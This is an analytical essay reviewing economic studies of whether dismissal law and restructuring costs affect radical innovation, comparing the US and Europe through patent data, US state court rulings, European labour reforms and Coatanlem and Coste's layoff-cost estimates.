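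The second row supports Hall and Soskice. Countries like Germany patent less in high-tech fields, and the gap remains after the adjustment for the United States. They also patent more in medium-high-tech fields, by about 35% in the first period and 65% in the second. So Taylor's objection doesn't refute the whole theory. Meelen and colleagues may have reached a different result from Taylor partly because they used European patents. Companies tend to file first in their home country, and about half of all applications to the American patent office come from Americans.

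The third row bears more directly on radical innovation, and it gives the theory much less support. In the 1990s, if 10% of a liberal economy's high-tech patents were radical, the figure for a country like Germany would have been about 7%. By the 2000s, this gap had shrunk and could have been due to chance, and the four liberalised economies had moved ahead of the liberal ones.

Those four economies have different dismissal rules. Denmark makes dismissal easy, but Sweden and Finland had moderately strict rules in the 1990s, so weak job protection can't explain their lead.

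The fields in which a country patents are only loosely related to how radical its patents are, with a correlation of 0.23. Meelen and colleagues cite earlier work by Castaldi and Los that classed only 5.75% of biotechnology patents as radical, compared with 2.76% for engines and engine parts. A country can therefore specialise in a fast-moving industry and still produce mostly incremental inventions there.

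Breakthroughs may depend partly on chance and happen in many places, while institutions may affect where they are developed further. If so, weak job protection would matter less for who makes the first discovery than for who builds an industry on it.

A radical move can also mean entering an industry unrelated to those a country already has. Boschma and Capone looked at trade data for 23 countries from 1995 to 2010 and found that liberal economies made such moves more often. This definition is closer to Hall and Soskice's idea of an entirely new product line, and the finding supports their argument. But a country can enter an industry that is new to it by using technology that others invented long ago.

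### Measuring job protection itself

All the tests so far put countries into groups, and the groups differ in much more than dismissal law. Murphy, Siedschlag and McQuinn (2012), in *Employment Protection and Innovation Intensity*, instead compared the OECD's scores for the strictness of job protection with patents per hour worked in the 1990s.

Across countries, the correlation between the strictness of job protection and patenting was −0.52, so stricter countries tended to patent less. The strictest ones, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal, patented very little, and the United States had the weakest protection and the most patents. But Britain, Ireland and Australia also had weak protection and patented little, while Japan, Finland and Sweden were among the leaders despite moderately strict rules. A correlation of this size would leave nearly three quarters of the variation between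 countries unexplained, and it does not show that strictness caused the rest. Southern European countries were also poorer and their industries did less research, which may help explain why they patented so little.

Murphy and colleagues then compared industries within the same country. If dismissal costs discourage innovation, strict rules should reduce patenting most in industries where layoffs are common. This design is better because it removes the influence of anything that affects all of a country's industries equally, such as its wealth or its universities.

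As expected, stricter protection was associated with significantly fewer patents in industries with frequent layoffs, and no single country drove the result. Rules on temporary contracts had a larger effect than rules on permanent staff. The overall pattern is consistent with Saint-Paul's argument that dismissal costs act as a heavier tax on riskier products.

However, patenting in the same industries was higher where unions and employers coordinated wages across the economy, which is typical of coordinated economies. It was lower where unemployment benefits were generous, which casts some doubt on the idea that combining such benefits with easy dismissal, as flexicurity does, would increase innovation.

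The study has two main limits. It counts patents but doesn't measure how radical they are, and it shows how innovation is distributed between industries but not whether countries with strict job protection innovate less overall. It also uses American patents, which favour American inventors, although the comparison within countries should reduce this bias.

Lorenz used a 2007 survey of 5,036 firms in the 27 countries then in the European Union. He counted a firm as a lead innovator if it did its own research continuously and had developed new or significantly improved products. Such firms made up 23.5% of the total, with 24% in Britain and 25% in Ireland, the two liberal economies, but 44% in Finland, 35% in France, 31% in Denmark and 29% in Germany. With about 200 firms per country, gaps of a few points mean little, but the liberal economies clearly did not lead.

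Lorenz then tested labour markets separately from other institutions. Firms were somewhat more likely to be lead innovators in countries where more people had recently started a job, though the result was only borderline significant. They were considerably more likely to be lead innovators in countries with well-developed adult education and training, and the two factors seemed to reinforce each other. Hall and Soskice's liberal economies instead combine job mobility with general skills learned early.

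The measures are imprecise because people start new jobs after resigning as well as after being dismissed, and a firm that steadily refines one product can qualify as a lead innovator. Lorenz acknowledges that his categories do not match the distinction between radical and incremental innovation.

### Why the tests are weak

The number of countries is small, and adding years or industries does little to make up for that. Meelen and colleagues have 2,400 observations, but these cover only 15 countries, in ten industries over 16 years, and a country's institutions change little from year to year. If job protection and innovation were unrelated, a sample of 16 countries would still show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in twenty by chance.

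Countries with similar dismissal laws also tend to have similar systems of finance and training, so any of the three could explain a difference in radical innovation between liberal and coordinated economies.

The exceptions are few, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. Switzerland has light job protection, but Meelen and colleagues group it with Germany because the two have similar wage-setting and networks of firms. An earlier study classified it as liberal or nearly so. In a sample of 15, such decisions can affect the result.

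Patents miss much innovation, especially in software. European law does not allow patents on computer programs as such. Hall and Soskice named software as a field that needs radical innovation, along with services such as advertising and corporate finance, but their thirty patent classes include information technology and no class for software. Meelen and colleagues had to leave out service industries.

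American internet and software companies that grew from the 1990s onwards therefore barely appear in this research, which probably makes American innovation look less radical than it was. This omission matters even more for frontier AI, because developers keep many of their training methods as trade secrets and publish others as papers.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of radical innovation too. Meelen and colleagues define the most-cited 10% of patents in each industry as radical, so every industry has the same share of radical patents, even one with no real breakthroughs. Citations also do not show whether an invention made existing skills obsolete, which is how Griffith and Macartney define radical innovation.

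Patents also do not record projects that failed or that firms never started. This omission is serious because the main argument against strict dismissal law is that it discourages risky projects.

### Bundles of institutions and the American exception

Defenders of Hall and Soskice can reply that the theory concerns whole sets of institutions, so dismissal law alone need not predict innovation. This is a fair answer to Murphy and colleagues' scatter of countries. Denmark, for instance, combines easy dismissal with strong unions and cooperation between firms, so Hall and Soskice would not expect American-style innovation there.

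However, the reply does not answer Taylor, because he tested whole sets of institutions, using Hall and Soskice's own classification. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are liberal economies on that classification, with flexible labour markets and the other institutions that are supposed to go with them. If the complete set were enough to produce radical innovation, these countries should have resembled the United States much more closely in his data. The reply also makes the theory a poor argument for changing dismissal law alone.

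The theory can also be defended on the grounds that it predicts what a country specialises in, not how much it produces. Britain could patent little per hour worked and still concentrate on radical fields. This distinction helps reconcile Meelen and colleagues' finding on fields with Murphy and colleagues' finding on quantity. But it limits what the theory can explain about a gap in frontier AI, where the United States leads in the amount of activity as well as in its type.

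How exceptional the United States is depends on the measure. Adjusted for income and globalisation, Meelen and colleagues' estimates imply that high-tech goods had about three times the weight in American exports that they would have in another liberal economy with an average export mix. The American lead in high-tech patenting was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Within high-tech industries, American patents were no more likely to be radical than those of the other liberal economies. The estimate for the 2000s was about a quarter lower for American patents, though that difference could also have been due to chance.

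The country evidence supports the claim that the United States concentrates more than other countries on high-technology industries. It gives weaker support to the idea that Americans make more radical inventions within those industries. It cannot show that at-will employment is the cause, because the United States also has a very large home market, leading research universities, heavy defence spending on technology and an unusual ability to attract foreign scientists. Taylor suggested that foreign investment and the movement of scientists and engineers between leading countries and others might matter more than domestic institutions.

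The best evidence on weak job protection in general is Murphy and colleagues' comparison of industries, because it measures the law directly and does not depend on the United States. It suggests that strict rules reduce patenting in industries where layoffs are common. However, Britain and Australia show that weak rules are far from sufficient for radical innovation.

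## What do studies of firms and of changes in the law find?

Comparisons between whole countries cannot separate the effects of dismissal law from those of the other differences between Germany and the United States. Economists have tried to reduce this problem by comparing subsidiaries of the same company in different countries, and by following firms before and after a change in the law.

Studies conflict on whether job protection raises or lowers total innovation, but their findings are more consistent on the kind of innovation it encourages. In most of them, firms whose staff are hard to dismiss work more on cutting production costs and on technology they already own, and less on new products and unfamiliar ideas.

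### One company, several countries

Griffith and Macartney tested their model on 1,378 subsidiaries of 343 multinationals in 12 European countries, using applications to the European Patent Office between 1997 and 2003. They compared subsidiaries of the same parent, so differences in management or funding between multinationals cannot explain the results.

Patent applications mostly cite other patents but sometimes cite scientific papers, and Griffith and Macartney treat a high share of scientific citations as a sign of radical innovation. They found that firms with such patents change their workforce more and that their industries have more volatile sales, which fits the idea that radical innovation forces firms to replace people. The measure is rough, because food production and finance come out among the most radical industries and a patent can cite many papers while making only a small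 advance.

Subsidiaries in countries with stricter protection applied for more patents, but a smaller share of those patents' citations were to science. Griffith and Macartney calculate what would happen if countries moved to the sample's average score on the OECD index for permanent staff. Lowering Germany's score from 2.8 to 2.3 would mean about 20% fewer patents and about 5% more radical innovation. Raising Denmark's from 1.6 to 2.3 would mean about 37% more patents and 6% less radical innovation.

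The 5% estimate holds the total number of citations fixed, so it describes how much science goes into a given amount of patenting. If Germany filed 20% fewer patents and each drew 5% more on science, its radical output would be 0.80 × 1.05, or 84% of what it was before. On these estimates, looser rules would make the average German patent more radical but reduce Germany's total radical innovation.

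The study also has weaknesses that better statistics could not fix. Dismissal laws barely changed during the period, so there are at most 12 levels of protection to compare. Countries with strict dismissal law also tend to coordinate wage bargaining (the correlation is 0.73). When Griffith and Macartney control for institutions like this, their estimate for total patents becomes much larger and less certain, which suggests that the data cannot separate the institutions' effects. Once they add controls, their estimate for radical innovation is mostly significant only at the lenient 10% level. Multinationals sometimes decide for tax reasons which subsidiary owns a patent, regardless of where the inventors work. The sample also doesn't include the United States.

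All these figures come from the 2010 working paper. The abstract of Griffith and Macartney's 2014 published version states the opposite about radical innovation, that a higher share of multinationals' innovation is technologically advanced where protection is strict. This is probably a drafting error, because Keum, in *Penalizing the Underdogs?*, and Belloc, in *Employee Representation Legislations and Innovation*, both cite the published article as finding more radical patenting where protection is weak. Belloc also puts the article's sample at about 2,200 firms, so the published estimates may differ in size from those above.

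### American states that limited at-will employment

Changes in the law allow a stronger test. American state courts adopted exceptions to at-will employment at different times, so researchers can compare firms in a state that has just adopted one with firms in states that have not. If, for example, patents per firm rise by 20% in the adopting states and by 8% elsewhere, researchers using this method, called difference-in-differences, attribute the extra 12 percentage points to the law. They assume that patenting in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

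Acharya and colleagues applied this method to the patents of listed American companies. The good-faith exception had the strongest effect of the three. In the 13 states that adopted it between 1970 and 1999, the annual number of patents rose by 12.2% relative to other states, and citations to those patents rose by 18.8%.

Several checks support the result. Patenting in the adopting states did not start to diverge before the courts acted, and began to rise about two years afterwards. The effect appears only in industries that innovate heavily. It remains when the sample excludes California and Massachusetts, which adopted the exception early and accounted for about a fifth of American patents. Judges deciding individual disputes were not trying to encourage research, so the rulings are unlikely to have been a response to innovation. In the 2012 working paper, Acharya and colleagues also found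 that start-ups opened 12.4% more new establishments in states with the exception.

The exception could make a dismissal very expensive. Acharya and colleagues cite a study of Californian trials between 1980 and 1986 in which dismissed employees won 68% of cases and received $650,000 on average, about 18 times the average plaintiff's yearly salary.

The result's implications for Europe depend on how broadly one reads the exception. If it only bans dismissals made in bad faith, a company can still close a failed project cheaply, and the study provides little evidence about the cost of restructuring in Germany or France. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019), in *Shielding Firm Value*, read it as a general ban on firing people without just cause. On that reading, it raises the cost of ordinary layoffs too.

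Bena and colleagues studied the same exception but separated process innovations, meaning new production methods, from other inventions, which are mostly new or improved products. They did this by analysing the text of patent claims, which define what a patent covers. For example, they classed a Ford patent on how to design an assembly line as a process innovation, but not one on a fuel pump.

After a state adopted the good-faith exception, process innovation by firms there rose by 6.1% to 8.9%, and other innovation barely changed. Bena and colleagues argue that costly dismissals make labour more expensive, so firms look for ways to use less of it. The firms that had been best at innovating also cut jobs and used more capital per worker. *Shielding firm value*, a 2022 journal article by Bena and colleagues, reports the same pattern.

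Two of their results are hard to explain if the exception works only by making protected inventors try harder. The increase was larger in industries where labour makes up a greater share of costs. It also appeared at companies whose lead inventors mostly worked outside the headquarters state, so the new rule did not protect them.

This effect is difficult to reconcile with the 12.2% increase in innovation that Acharya and colleagues found. Process innovation made up 19.5% of the total in 1975 and 32.2% in 1997, so even an 8.9% rise in it would increase total innovation by only about 3%. Part of the gap could come from counting claims instead of whole patents. Because R&D spending did not rise significantly, Acharya and colleagues rejected the idea that firms were just shifting to labour-saving technology. But a firm can redirect its researchers towards production methods without spending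 more on R&D.

Keum, a management researcher, found the opposite effect from a different rule, the implied contract exception. He started from the observation that firms that fall behind their competitors have less to lose and more reason to experiment. In his data, falling behind raises a firm's patent applications by 3.5%, but this increase disappears in states with the implied contract exception.

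The reduction in patenting was mostly in radical patents, which require a firm to change its staff and other resources, and in the patents that later patents cite most. Firms that had fallen behind also hired fewer inventors from outside and dismissed fewer of their own. These results are close to what Griffith and Macartney's model predicts. However, after accounting for firms' competitive position, Keum found that the exception increased innovation in industries that change slowly.

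The implied contract exception plausibly matters for research staff, because Autor and colleagues found that its longer-term effect on employment was greatest for older and more-educated workers, who are the most likely to sue.

The most recent of these studies, *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security* (2025), by David Wehrheim, Eduardo Melero and Neus Palomeras, follows 82,000 inventors at listed American firms, according to Wehrheim's 2026 summary, *What kind of innovation do you want to create?*. After states restricted dismissals between 1980 and 1999, inventors there drew more on their employer's existing technology, and their inventions became less novel but more valuable to the employer.

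The explanation is that inventors who expect to stay have more reason to learn things useful only at their firm. This is Hall and Soskice's argument about German machine-tool workers, applied to American researchers. It counts against the view that security encourages scientists to take risks, at least for people whose job is to invent. Wehrheim notes that protection has been shown to increase innovation among other employees because they feel safer if they fail.

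In *Firing Costs and Inventor Turnover*, Ekinci conjectures that the effect of dismissal law on whether inventors leave also depends on how much of their knowledge a competing firm could use.

These American studies use the same kind of court rulings from the same decades and mostly the same listed companies, so they are closer to several analyses of one natural experiment than to independent tests. Almost none of them provide evidence about start-ups.

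### Changes in national law

The earlier paper by Acharya and colleagues used an index of dismissal law in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and India for 1970–2006. When a country's index rose by one standard deviation, the number of patents rose by 6.1%, the number of firms with patents by 7.0%, and citations by 9.2%. Patents by individuals did not change, as one would expect, since independent inventors gain nothing from dismissal law.

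The five countries studied made few big changes in law, however. The main ones were in Britain and France in the 1970s and in the United States in 1989, so other events around those dates could distort the result. Controlling for a government's political leanings and for each country's trend only partly solves this problem.

Acharya and colleagues also tested the American change, the WARN Act, by looking for a jump in patenting at its threshold of 100 employees. After the law, firms just above the threshold filed more patents than firms just below it, and their patents were cited more. The researchers found no such jump at 50 or 150 employees. But few companies that patent have almost exactly 100 employees, and the researchers sorted them by their size in 1987, two years before the law took effect. Two months' notice also seems unlikely to make much difference to how hard an engineer works.

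Francis, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Labor Law and Innovation Revisited*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from 20 OECD countries other than the United States. After a large increase in protection, firms filed 5.10% fewer patents, and citations fell by 5.46%, compared with firms in the same industry in countries where the law did not change. The decline appeared within two years, with no sign of it before the law changed.

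They propose two reasons. One is that protected inventors shirk, since each inventor's output fell. The other is that firms became slower to replace people. Firms hired fewer inventors, and inventors became less likely to leave, especially the less productive ones. The evidence for shirking is weaker, because an inventor working just as hard on a project that should have been closed would also produce fewer patents.

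Both results could be right if the effect depends on how strict the law was to start with. Francis and colleagues found a much larger decline in civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, which generally have stricter labour laws than common-law countries. Some protection might stop employers from cheating inventors, but much stricter protection might mainly stop firms from changing direction. Acharya and colleagues' model also implies that very large damages would discourage firms from taking on innovative projects. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

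Since 2000, European governments have changed the rules for permanent staff very little, but several have made fixed-term contracts easier to use. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) covers 18 countries from 2000 to 2016, five of which substantially loosened their rules on fixed-term contracts: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden. Italy replaced a short list of permitted reasons for using a fixed-term contract with one general reason.

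Manera and Uccioli used an official survey that asks manufacturers whether they have recently introduced new products or production methods. In the long run, looser rules raised the share of innovative firms that introduced new products by 10 percentage points, or 15%. The share that introduced only new production methods fell by 10 points, or 35%. The total amount of innovation hardly changed.

This result is the mirror image of what Bena and colleagues found in America, and it comes from different countries, a different kind of rule and a different measure of innovation. Only 8% of the innovative firms in the survey patent anything, so the survey captures much innovation that patent studies miss.

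But the survey counts a product as new if it is new to the firm, even if a rival has sold it for years, so the finding is about firms' willingness to enter new lines of business and can't show whether they invent anything radical. The treated group is also small, and Germany's labour market went through other large reforms in the same period.

A study of a Spanish reform provides some support. According to Manera and Uccioli, *Labor market reform and innovation* (2021), by María García-Vega, Richard Kneller and Joel Stiebale, found that less strict labour law led to more product-related inventions.

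France provides the main evidence against the idea that strict rules hold back radical innovation in particular. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, including the duty to draw up a job protection plan for larger layoffs. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen showed that firms just below this size are less likely to innovate and respond less when demand for their products grows. They estimate that the rules reduce French innovation by a little over 5%, and the loss falls on incremental innovation.

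Their explanation is that a small improvement may not be worth making if it takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 and brings in the extra rules, while a breakthrough that would take it to 500 is worth making anyway. This is a reasonable account of a growing firm, but it doesn't explain how a company that already has 5,000 employees decides whether to start a project it might have to close. Crossing the threshold also triggers many rules at once, and dismissal law is only one of them.

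Belloc studied workers' rights to take part in running their companies, using data on 21 manufacturing sectors in the same five countries as Acharya and colleagues. Stronger rights went with more patenting where dismissal was costly. He reasons that a right to share in an invention's profits is worth little if the employer can fire you before paying. The estimated effect was about 30 times larger in pharmaceuticals than in fabricated metals, which fits the idea that these rights matter most in industries that rely most on employees' knowledge. He also describes a study of 148 German manufacturers, which found no harm to patenting from a 1976 law that gave employees half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards.

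### A flaw in the standard method

Most of the American studies depend on states adopting a rule at different times. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) explain in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* why the usual way of analysing such cases can give a wrong answer.

Comparisons between states can mislead because states that adopted the rule early become part of the comparison group for states that adopt it later. Suppose a rule adds 2% to patenting every year after a court adopts it, and Massachusetts adopts it in 1977 and California in 1980. Between 1980 and 1985, the rule adds 10% to patenting in both states. A comparison of the two over those years would show no effect, although the rule raised patenting in both. If the effect faded over time instead, the comparison would exaggerate it.

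This problem matters less when many states never adopted the rule. Only 13 states adopted the good-faith exception, so the other 37 can serve as a clean comparison, which makes the estimates of Acharya and colleagues and of Bena and colleagues less vulnerable. Both groups also found effects that took years to appear, and when effects grow over time, the usual method is more likely to understate than overstate them.

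The implied contract exception is different, since 41 states had adopted it by 1999, leaving few without it. Keum's results are therefore more exposed to the problem, though he compares firms that have fallen behind with others in the same state, which should remove some of the bias.

Acharya and colleagues published their estimate in 2014, before economists developed the newer estimators that correct for this. The 12.2% figure is worth re-estimating with them, because much of the case that job protection helps innovation depends on it. Manera and Uccioli used one of the newer methods to check that their five countries were not already diverging from the others before the reforms.

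Newer estimators would not solve the shortage of cases. California and Massachusetts dominate patenting among the states with the good-faith exception, and several of the others, such as Alaska, Montana and Wyoming, have few companies that patent. The result holds without California and Massachusetts, but it then depends on a few medium-sized states.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows what each study found. The rows describe the effect of stricter rules, except for Manera and Uccioli, who studied looser ones.

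| Study | Rule | Total innovation | Kind of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and Macartney | Rules on dismissing permanent staff, 12 European countries | More | Smaller share draws on science |
| Acharya and colleagues | Good-faith exception, US states | More | More citations |
| Bena and colleagues | Good-faith exception, US states | Slightly more | More production methods, little change in the rest |
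| Keum | Implied contract exception, US states | Less at firms that have fallen behind | Fewer radical patents at those firms |
| *The Paradox of Inventors’ Job Security* | Limits on dismissal, US states | Not the main question | Less novel, more useful to the employer |
| Acharya and colleagues | National dismissal law, 5 countries | More | More citations |
| Francis and colleagues | Large increases in protection, 20 countries | Less | Fewer citations |
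| Manera and Uccioli | Looser rules on temporary contracts, 18 countries | No change | More new products, fewer firms changing only production |
| Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen | Rules that start at 50 employees, France | Less | Mostly incremental innovation lost |

Part of the conflict comes from grouping very different rules together. A rule against bad-faith dismissal mainly restrains employers who would fire someone to avoid paying for their success. The implied contract exception, mass-layoff rules and severance also make it more expensive to drop a failed project or replace outdated skills. The American good-faith exception produced the best results for innovation, and broader national laws produced worse ones in the study by Francis and colleagues. But the five-country paper by Acharya and colleagues found gains from national dismissal laws.

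Researchers also disagree about whether rules on permanent or temporary staff matter more. Griffith and Macartney found that the rules for permanent staff had the clearer effect, while Murphy and colleagues found the opposite when they compared industries. Manera and Uccioli could study only the rules on temporary contracts, because the other rules hardly changed. A firm that wants to try a new product probably cares most about whether it can end the jobs cheaply if the product fails, and a fixed-term contract allows this where dismissing permanent staff is expensive.

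Other differences come from what the studies measure. Citations from later patents show how influential an invention was, not how radical it was. If protected inventors build more on their own firm's earlier patents, those patents will receive more citations unless researchers exclude a firm's citations of its own patents. So both the rise in citations that Acharya and colleagues found and a rise in the number of patents could coexist with the fall in novelty that Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras found.

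The effect of job protection also depends on the kind of firm. It affects firms that need to change direction, but Keum expected it to have little effect on leading firms, which mostly improve what they have. An average across all firms includes both kinds, so it can be positive even if protection hurts the firms that would otherwise have produced the most radical work. Bena and colleagues likewise found that firms good at innovating adapted to the good-faith exception without losing value, while others did much worse.

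### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that job protection pushes firms towards production methods and technology they already have, and away from new products and unfamiliar technology. Studies find this in American patents and European surveys, after rules became stricter and after they became looser, and in inventors' work as well as firms' choices. The main exception is the French threshold study, which is about firms that are avoiding growth.

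This is not quite the same as saying that protection reduces radical innovation, because a new product can be a copy and a new production method can be a breakthrough, as the moving assembly line was. Keum, the study of inventors' job security, and Griffith and Macartney provide more direct evidence on radical innovation. All three point to less of it, at least as a share of the total, but each defines it differently, and the only European study among them is a comparison at a single point in time.

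The evidence on the total amount of innovation is much less clear. Acharya and colleagues may well be right that protection from bad-faith dismissal makes inventors more productive, since the theory is sensible and the timing fits. I would put less weight on the size of their estimate, because Bena and colleagues imply a much smaller total effect from the same rule. There is also little evidence that strict European laws greatly reduce innovation overall. Francis and colleagues estimate a loss of about 5% after a large change in the law, and the French estimate is similar.

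Nobody has studied what would happen if a country such as Germany made it much easier to dismiss permanent staff, because no such reform took place in the periods these studies cover. The estimates for Germany are extrapolated from differences between countries. None of the studies measures what companies pay to close a failed project, an amount that depends mostly on bargaining in Germany and France.

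## How much more does a failed project cost in Europe, and does that explain its weak technology investment?

Two French entrepreneurs, Yann Coatanlem and Olivier Coste, estimate that restructuring costs several times as much, relative to pay, in Germany and France as in the United States. They argue that this is a main reason Europe invests so little in technology. The difference in cost is probably real, although the averages look more precise than they are. The evidence that it explains most of the investment gap is much weaker.

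*Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2024) follows reasoning close to Saint-Paul's but uses actual company spending in place of an assumed dismissal cost. It puts technology R&D in 2022 at €300 billion for American companies and €54 billion for European ones. In all other industries, European companies spent slightly more on R&D than American ones, €238 billion against €226 billion. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness repeated the paper's point about restructuring costs.

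### From annual reports to months of pay

Listed companies have to report what they spend on restructuring, but they usually publish one worldwide total, which can include write-offs on buildings and equipment. For *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) collected about 250 restructuring plans and kept those for which they could isolate the spending on staff in one country. They took the number of layoffs in EU countries mostly from a database run by Eurofound, an EU agency, and left out plans with fewer than 100 layoffs.

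The German chipmaker Infineon is one of their clearer cases. In May 2024 it announced 500 layoffs in Germany, and it reported €140 million in costs for the plan:

- €140 million ÷ 500 people = €280,000 per person
- €280,000 ÷ €67,000, the average salary at Infineon = about 4.2 years, or 50 months

The salary figure is the weak point of this estimate. Infineon employs many people in lower-wage countries such as Malaysia, so its German staff probably earn more than the company average. If the people it dismissed earned €90,000, the cost would be 37 months of salary.

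American companies publish the pay of their median employee but not the average, so the paper estimates the average by multiplying the median by 1.5. This estimate includes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay at American technology firms. Including them makes the American cost figure somewhat lower than it would be if based on salary alone.

The table shows the average for each country, weighted by the number of layoffs in each plan, next to what the country's technology and biotechnology companies spend on R&D.

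| Country | Plans used | Restructuring cost, months of pay | Technology and biotech R&D, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4 | 2.5 | about 2.9 |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | about 1.8 |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 0.6 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | not stated |
| France | 15 | 38 | 0.4 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 0.1 |
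| Spain | 12 | 63 | 0.1 |

The paper is inconsistent about the top two R&D figures. The main text puts Denmark at 2.9% and Switzerland at 1.8%, but the summary puts Switzerland at 3%. The table uses the summary's figure because Roche and Novartis are very large relative to the Swiss economy and because the published statistical fit is easier to reproduce with 3%.

### How solid are the cost figures?

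The best evidence that layoffs cost far more in Europe than in the United States comes from a single company, so differences in management or industry can't explain the gap. Coatanlem and Coste used details published by Vallourec, a French maker of steel tubes, to compare its layoffs in three countries. The company spent 38 months of pay per person laid off in France in 2020, 39 in Germany that year and 25 in Germany in 2022, but only 2.3 in the United States.

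The averages are less reliable, because costs vary widely within a country. In Spain they range from 2 months of salary at the energy company Holaluz to 157 at Vodafone. Many of the highest figures come from banks, utilities and former telephone monopolies that pay long-serving staff to retire early. Telefónica's 2021 offer was for employees aged 55 or over with more than 15 years' service, and 2,700 people left at a cost of more than nine years' salary each. The authors say their Italian average surprised them, because in their experience a plan there costs 24 to 30 months.

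A team hired three years ago to try out a new technology would cost far less than that to dismiss. The paper's rule of thumb for European severance is one month's pay per year of service, often capped at about 12 months. The paper acknowledges that younger companies probably pay less, but it has no data on how long the dismissed people had worked at their companies. In Germany, however, the cost of closing a young project also depends on who else works at the site, because of social selection.

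To allow for unusual companies, they recalculated with the 30th percentile of plans in each high-cost country instead of the average, and the ranking of countries and its link with R&D persisted. They also point out that companies everywhere tend to overstate restructuring charges, because this makes their operating profit look higher, so overstatement cannot explain a gap between countries.

The gap between American and European layoff costs is smaller in cash than in months of pay. Google's 2023 layoffs cost about $175,000 per person, according to Works in Progress, and Vallourec's in France cost €168,000. Google's engineers earn far more than Vallourec's steelworkers, so a similar sum is a much smaller multiple of their pay. Months of pay are the useful measure of what it costs to cut a given amount of payroll. But a company deciding where to put 500 engineers would compare the cash cost,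 and would also count the lower salaries it would pay in Europe during the project.

Severance figures also leave out the time it takes to cut jobs. Coatanlem and Coste found that companies expected to take an average of 4.3 years to complete about 170 German job-cut plans, most of which covered more than 500 people. Only 11% expected to finish within a year. French companies expected to take 2.2 years, for smaller plans. Some of the delay is voluntary, because many firms choose to wait for people to retire. The steelmaker Salzgitter, for example, announced that it would cut 500 to 800 jobs over ten years, during which far more of its staff would reach retirement age.

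Several countries also limit rehiring. In France, workers dismissed in a mass layoff get priority for suitable vacancies for a year if they ask for it. The paper overstates this as a ban on hiring people with similar skills during that year. But it also reports that companies often freeze hiring altogether to avoid lawsuits, which may hurt a technology company more than the severance.

The low-cost countries have the weakest data. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, cut 1,000 jobs in 2016 and 1,300 in 2018 without reporting any restructuring cost. The energy company Ørsted, the wind-turbine maker Vestas and the medical-device maker Coloplast also reported no cost for their plans. The paper enters all of these as zero, but the companies more likely counted the money as ordinary operating expenses. Danish law entitles salaried staff to between three and six months' notice after half a year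 in the job, so a true average of 3.3 months for them would be surprisingly low. One of the two Danish cases the paper calls very solid, the insurer Alm. Brand, cost 6.7 months, about the same as the American average.

Switzerland's average comes from four plans over 25 years, none of which separates Swiss costs from foreign ones. Two of them cover the layoffs after UBS took over Credit Suisse, in which at least a third of the affected staff were in Switzerland. For other countries, plans like these were excluded when the national cost could not be isolated. Closing a project is clearly cheap in Denmark and Switzerland, but these figures aren't enough to establish that it is cheaper there than in the United States.

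### Five projects, one success

Coatanlem and Coste use a hypothetical software company to show why restructuring costs matter for investment. The company invests 20 million in each of five projects, and four fail. The fifth becomes a business with annual revenue of 100 million and an operating profit of 20 million, which the market values at 20 times that profit, or 400 million.

Each failure brings a layoff bill. Staff costs in software are about 40% of revenue, and salaries make up about 80% of staff costs (82% in Germany). So the bill for closing a business with revenue of 100 million is

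- in the United States, 100 × 40% × 80% × 7/12 = about 19 million
- in Germany, 100 × 40% × 82% × 31/12 = about 85 million

The five projects together are then worth

- in the United States, 400 − (5 × 20) − (4 × 19) = 224 million
- in Germany, 400 − (5 × 20) − (4 × 85) = −40 million

A German company that made this bet repeatedly would lose money, while an American one would do very well.

The example uses a failure rate of 80%, and the result is sensitive to it. Suppose a project has a probability p of failing, a success is worth V, the investment is I and the layoff bill is L. The project breaks even when (1 − p) × V = I + p × L, which gives

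p = (V − I) / (V + L)

The American company breaks even at a failure rate of 380/419, or about 91%, and the German company at 380/485, or about 78%. Both would therefore accept projects with a failure rate below 78%, but only the American company would accept those between 78% and 91%. The paper puts the German limit at 50%, which contradicts its own numbers. At a 50% failure rate, a German project would still have an expected profit of 137 million on an investment of 20 million.

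It matters a great deal whether the true failure rate is 80% or, say, 70%, but the paper acknowledges that it has no satisfactory measure. It cites a RAND survey that found 80% of AI projects failing, but notes that the survey is mostly about businesses adopting new technology. It treats data on product launches as more convincing. Google has ended 51.5% of the products it launched, and in 2022 five of ten new products at Meta failed. The paper reaches its estimate of about 80% by assuming that many other projects fail before launch.

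But projects that fail before launch usually have small teams, and the example uses the layoff bill of a business with revenue of 100 million for every failure. Such a business spends 40 million a year on staff, while the failed project has spent only 20 million in total, so it can't have as many people to dismiss. The table shows the results for smaller teams, with everything else in the example unchanged.

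| Yearly staff costs of a failed project | Five projects, US | Five projects, Germany | Break-even failure rate, US | Break-even failure rate, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million (the paper's example) | 224 million | −40 million | 91% | 78% |
| 20 million | 263 million | 131 million | 93% | 86% |
| 10 million | 281 million | 215 million | 94% | 90% |

A mixed case is probably more realistic. Suppose three of the four failures happen early, with staff costs of 10 million a year, and one happens after a full launch. The five projects are then worth about 267 million in the United States and 150 million in Germany. The German company makes money, but more than 40% less than the American one.

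Layoffs are only part of the cost of failure. Coatanlem and Coste's example leaves out the losses a business runs up while the company negotiates its closure, which they argue in the 2024 paper can be much larger than severance. A launched product can also be very expensive to abandon. Audi built the Q8 e-tron, an electric car that sold poorly, at a factory in Brussels. Works in Progress reports that closing the factory cost €610 million in payments to staff, more than writing off all its assets.

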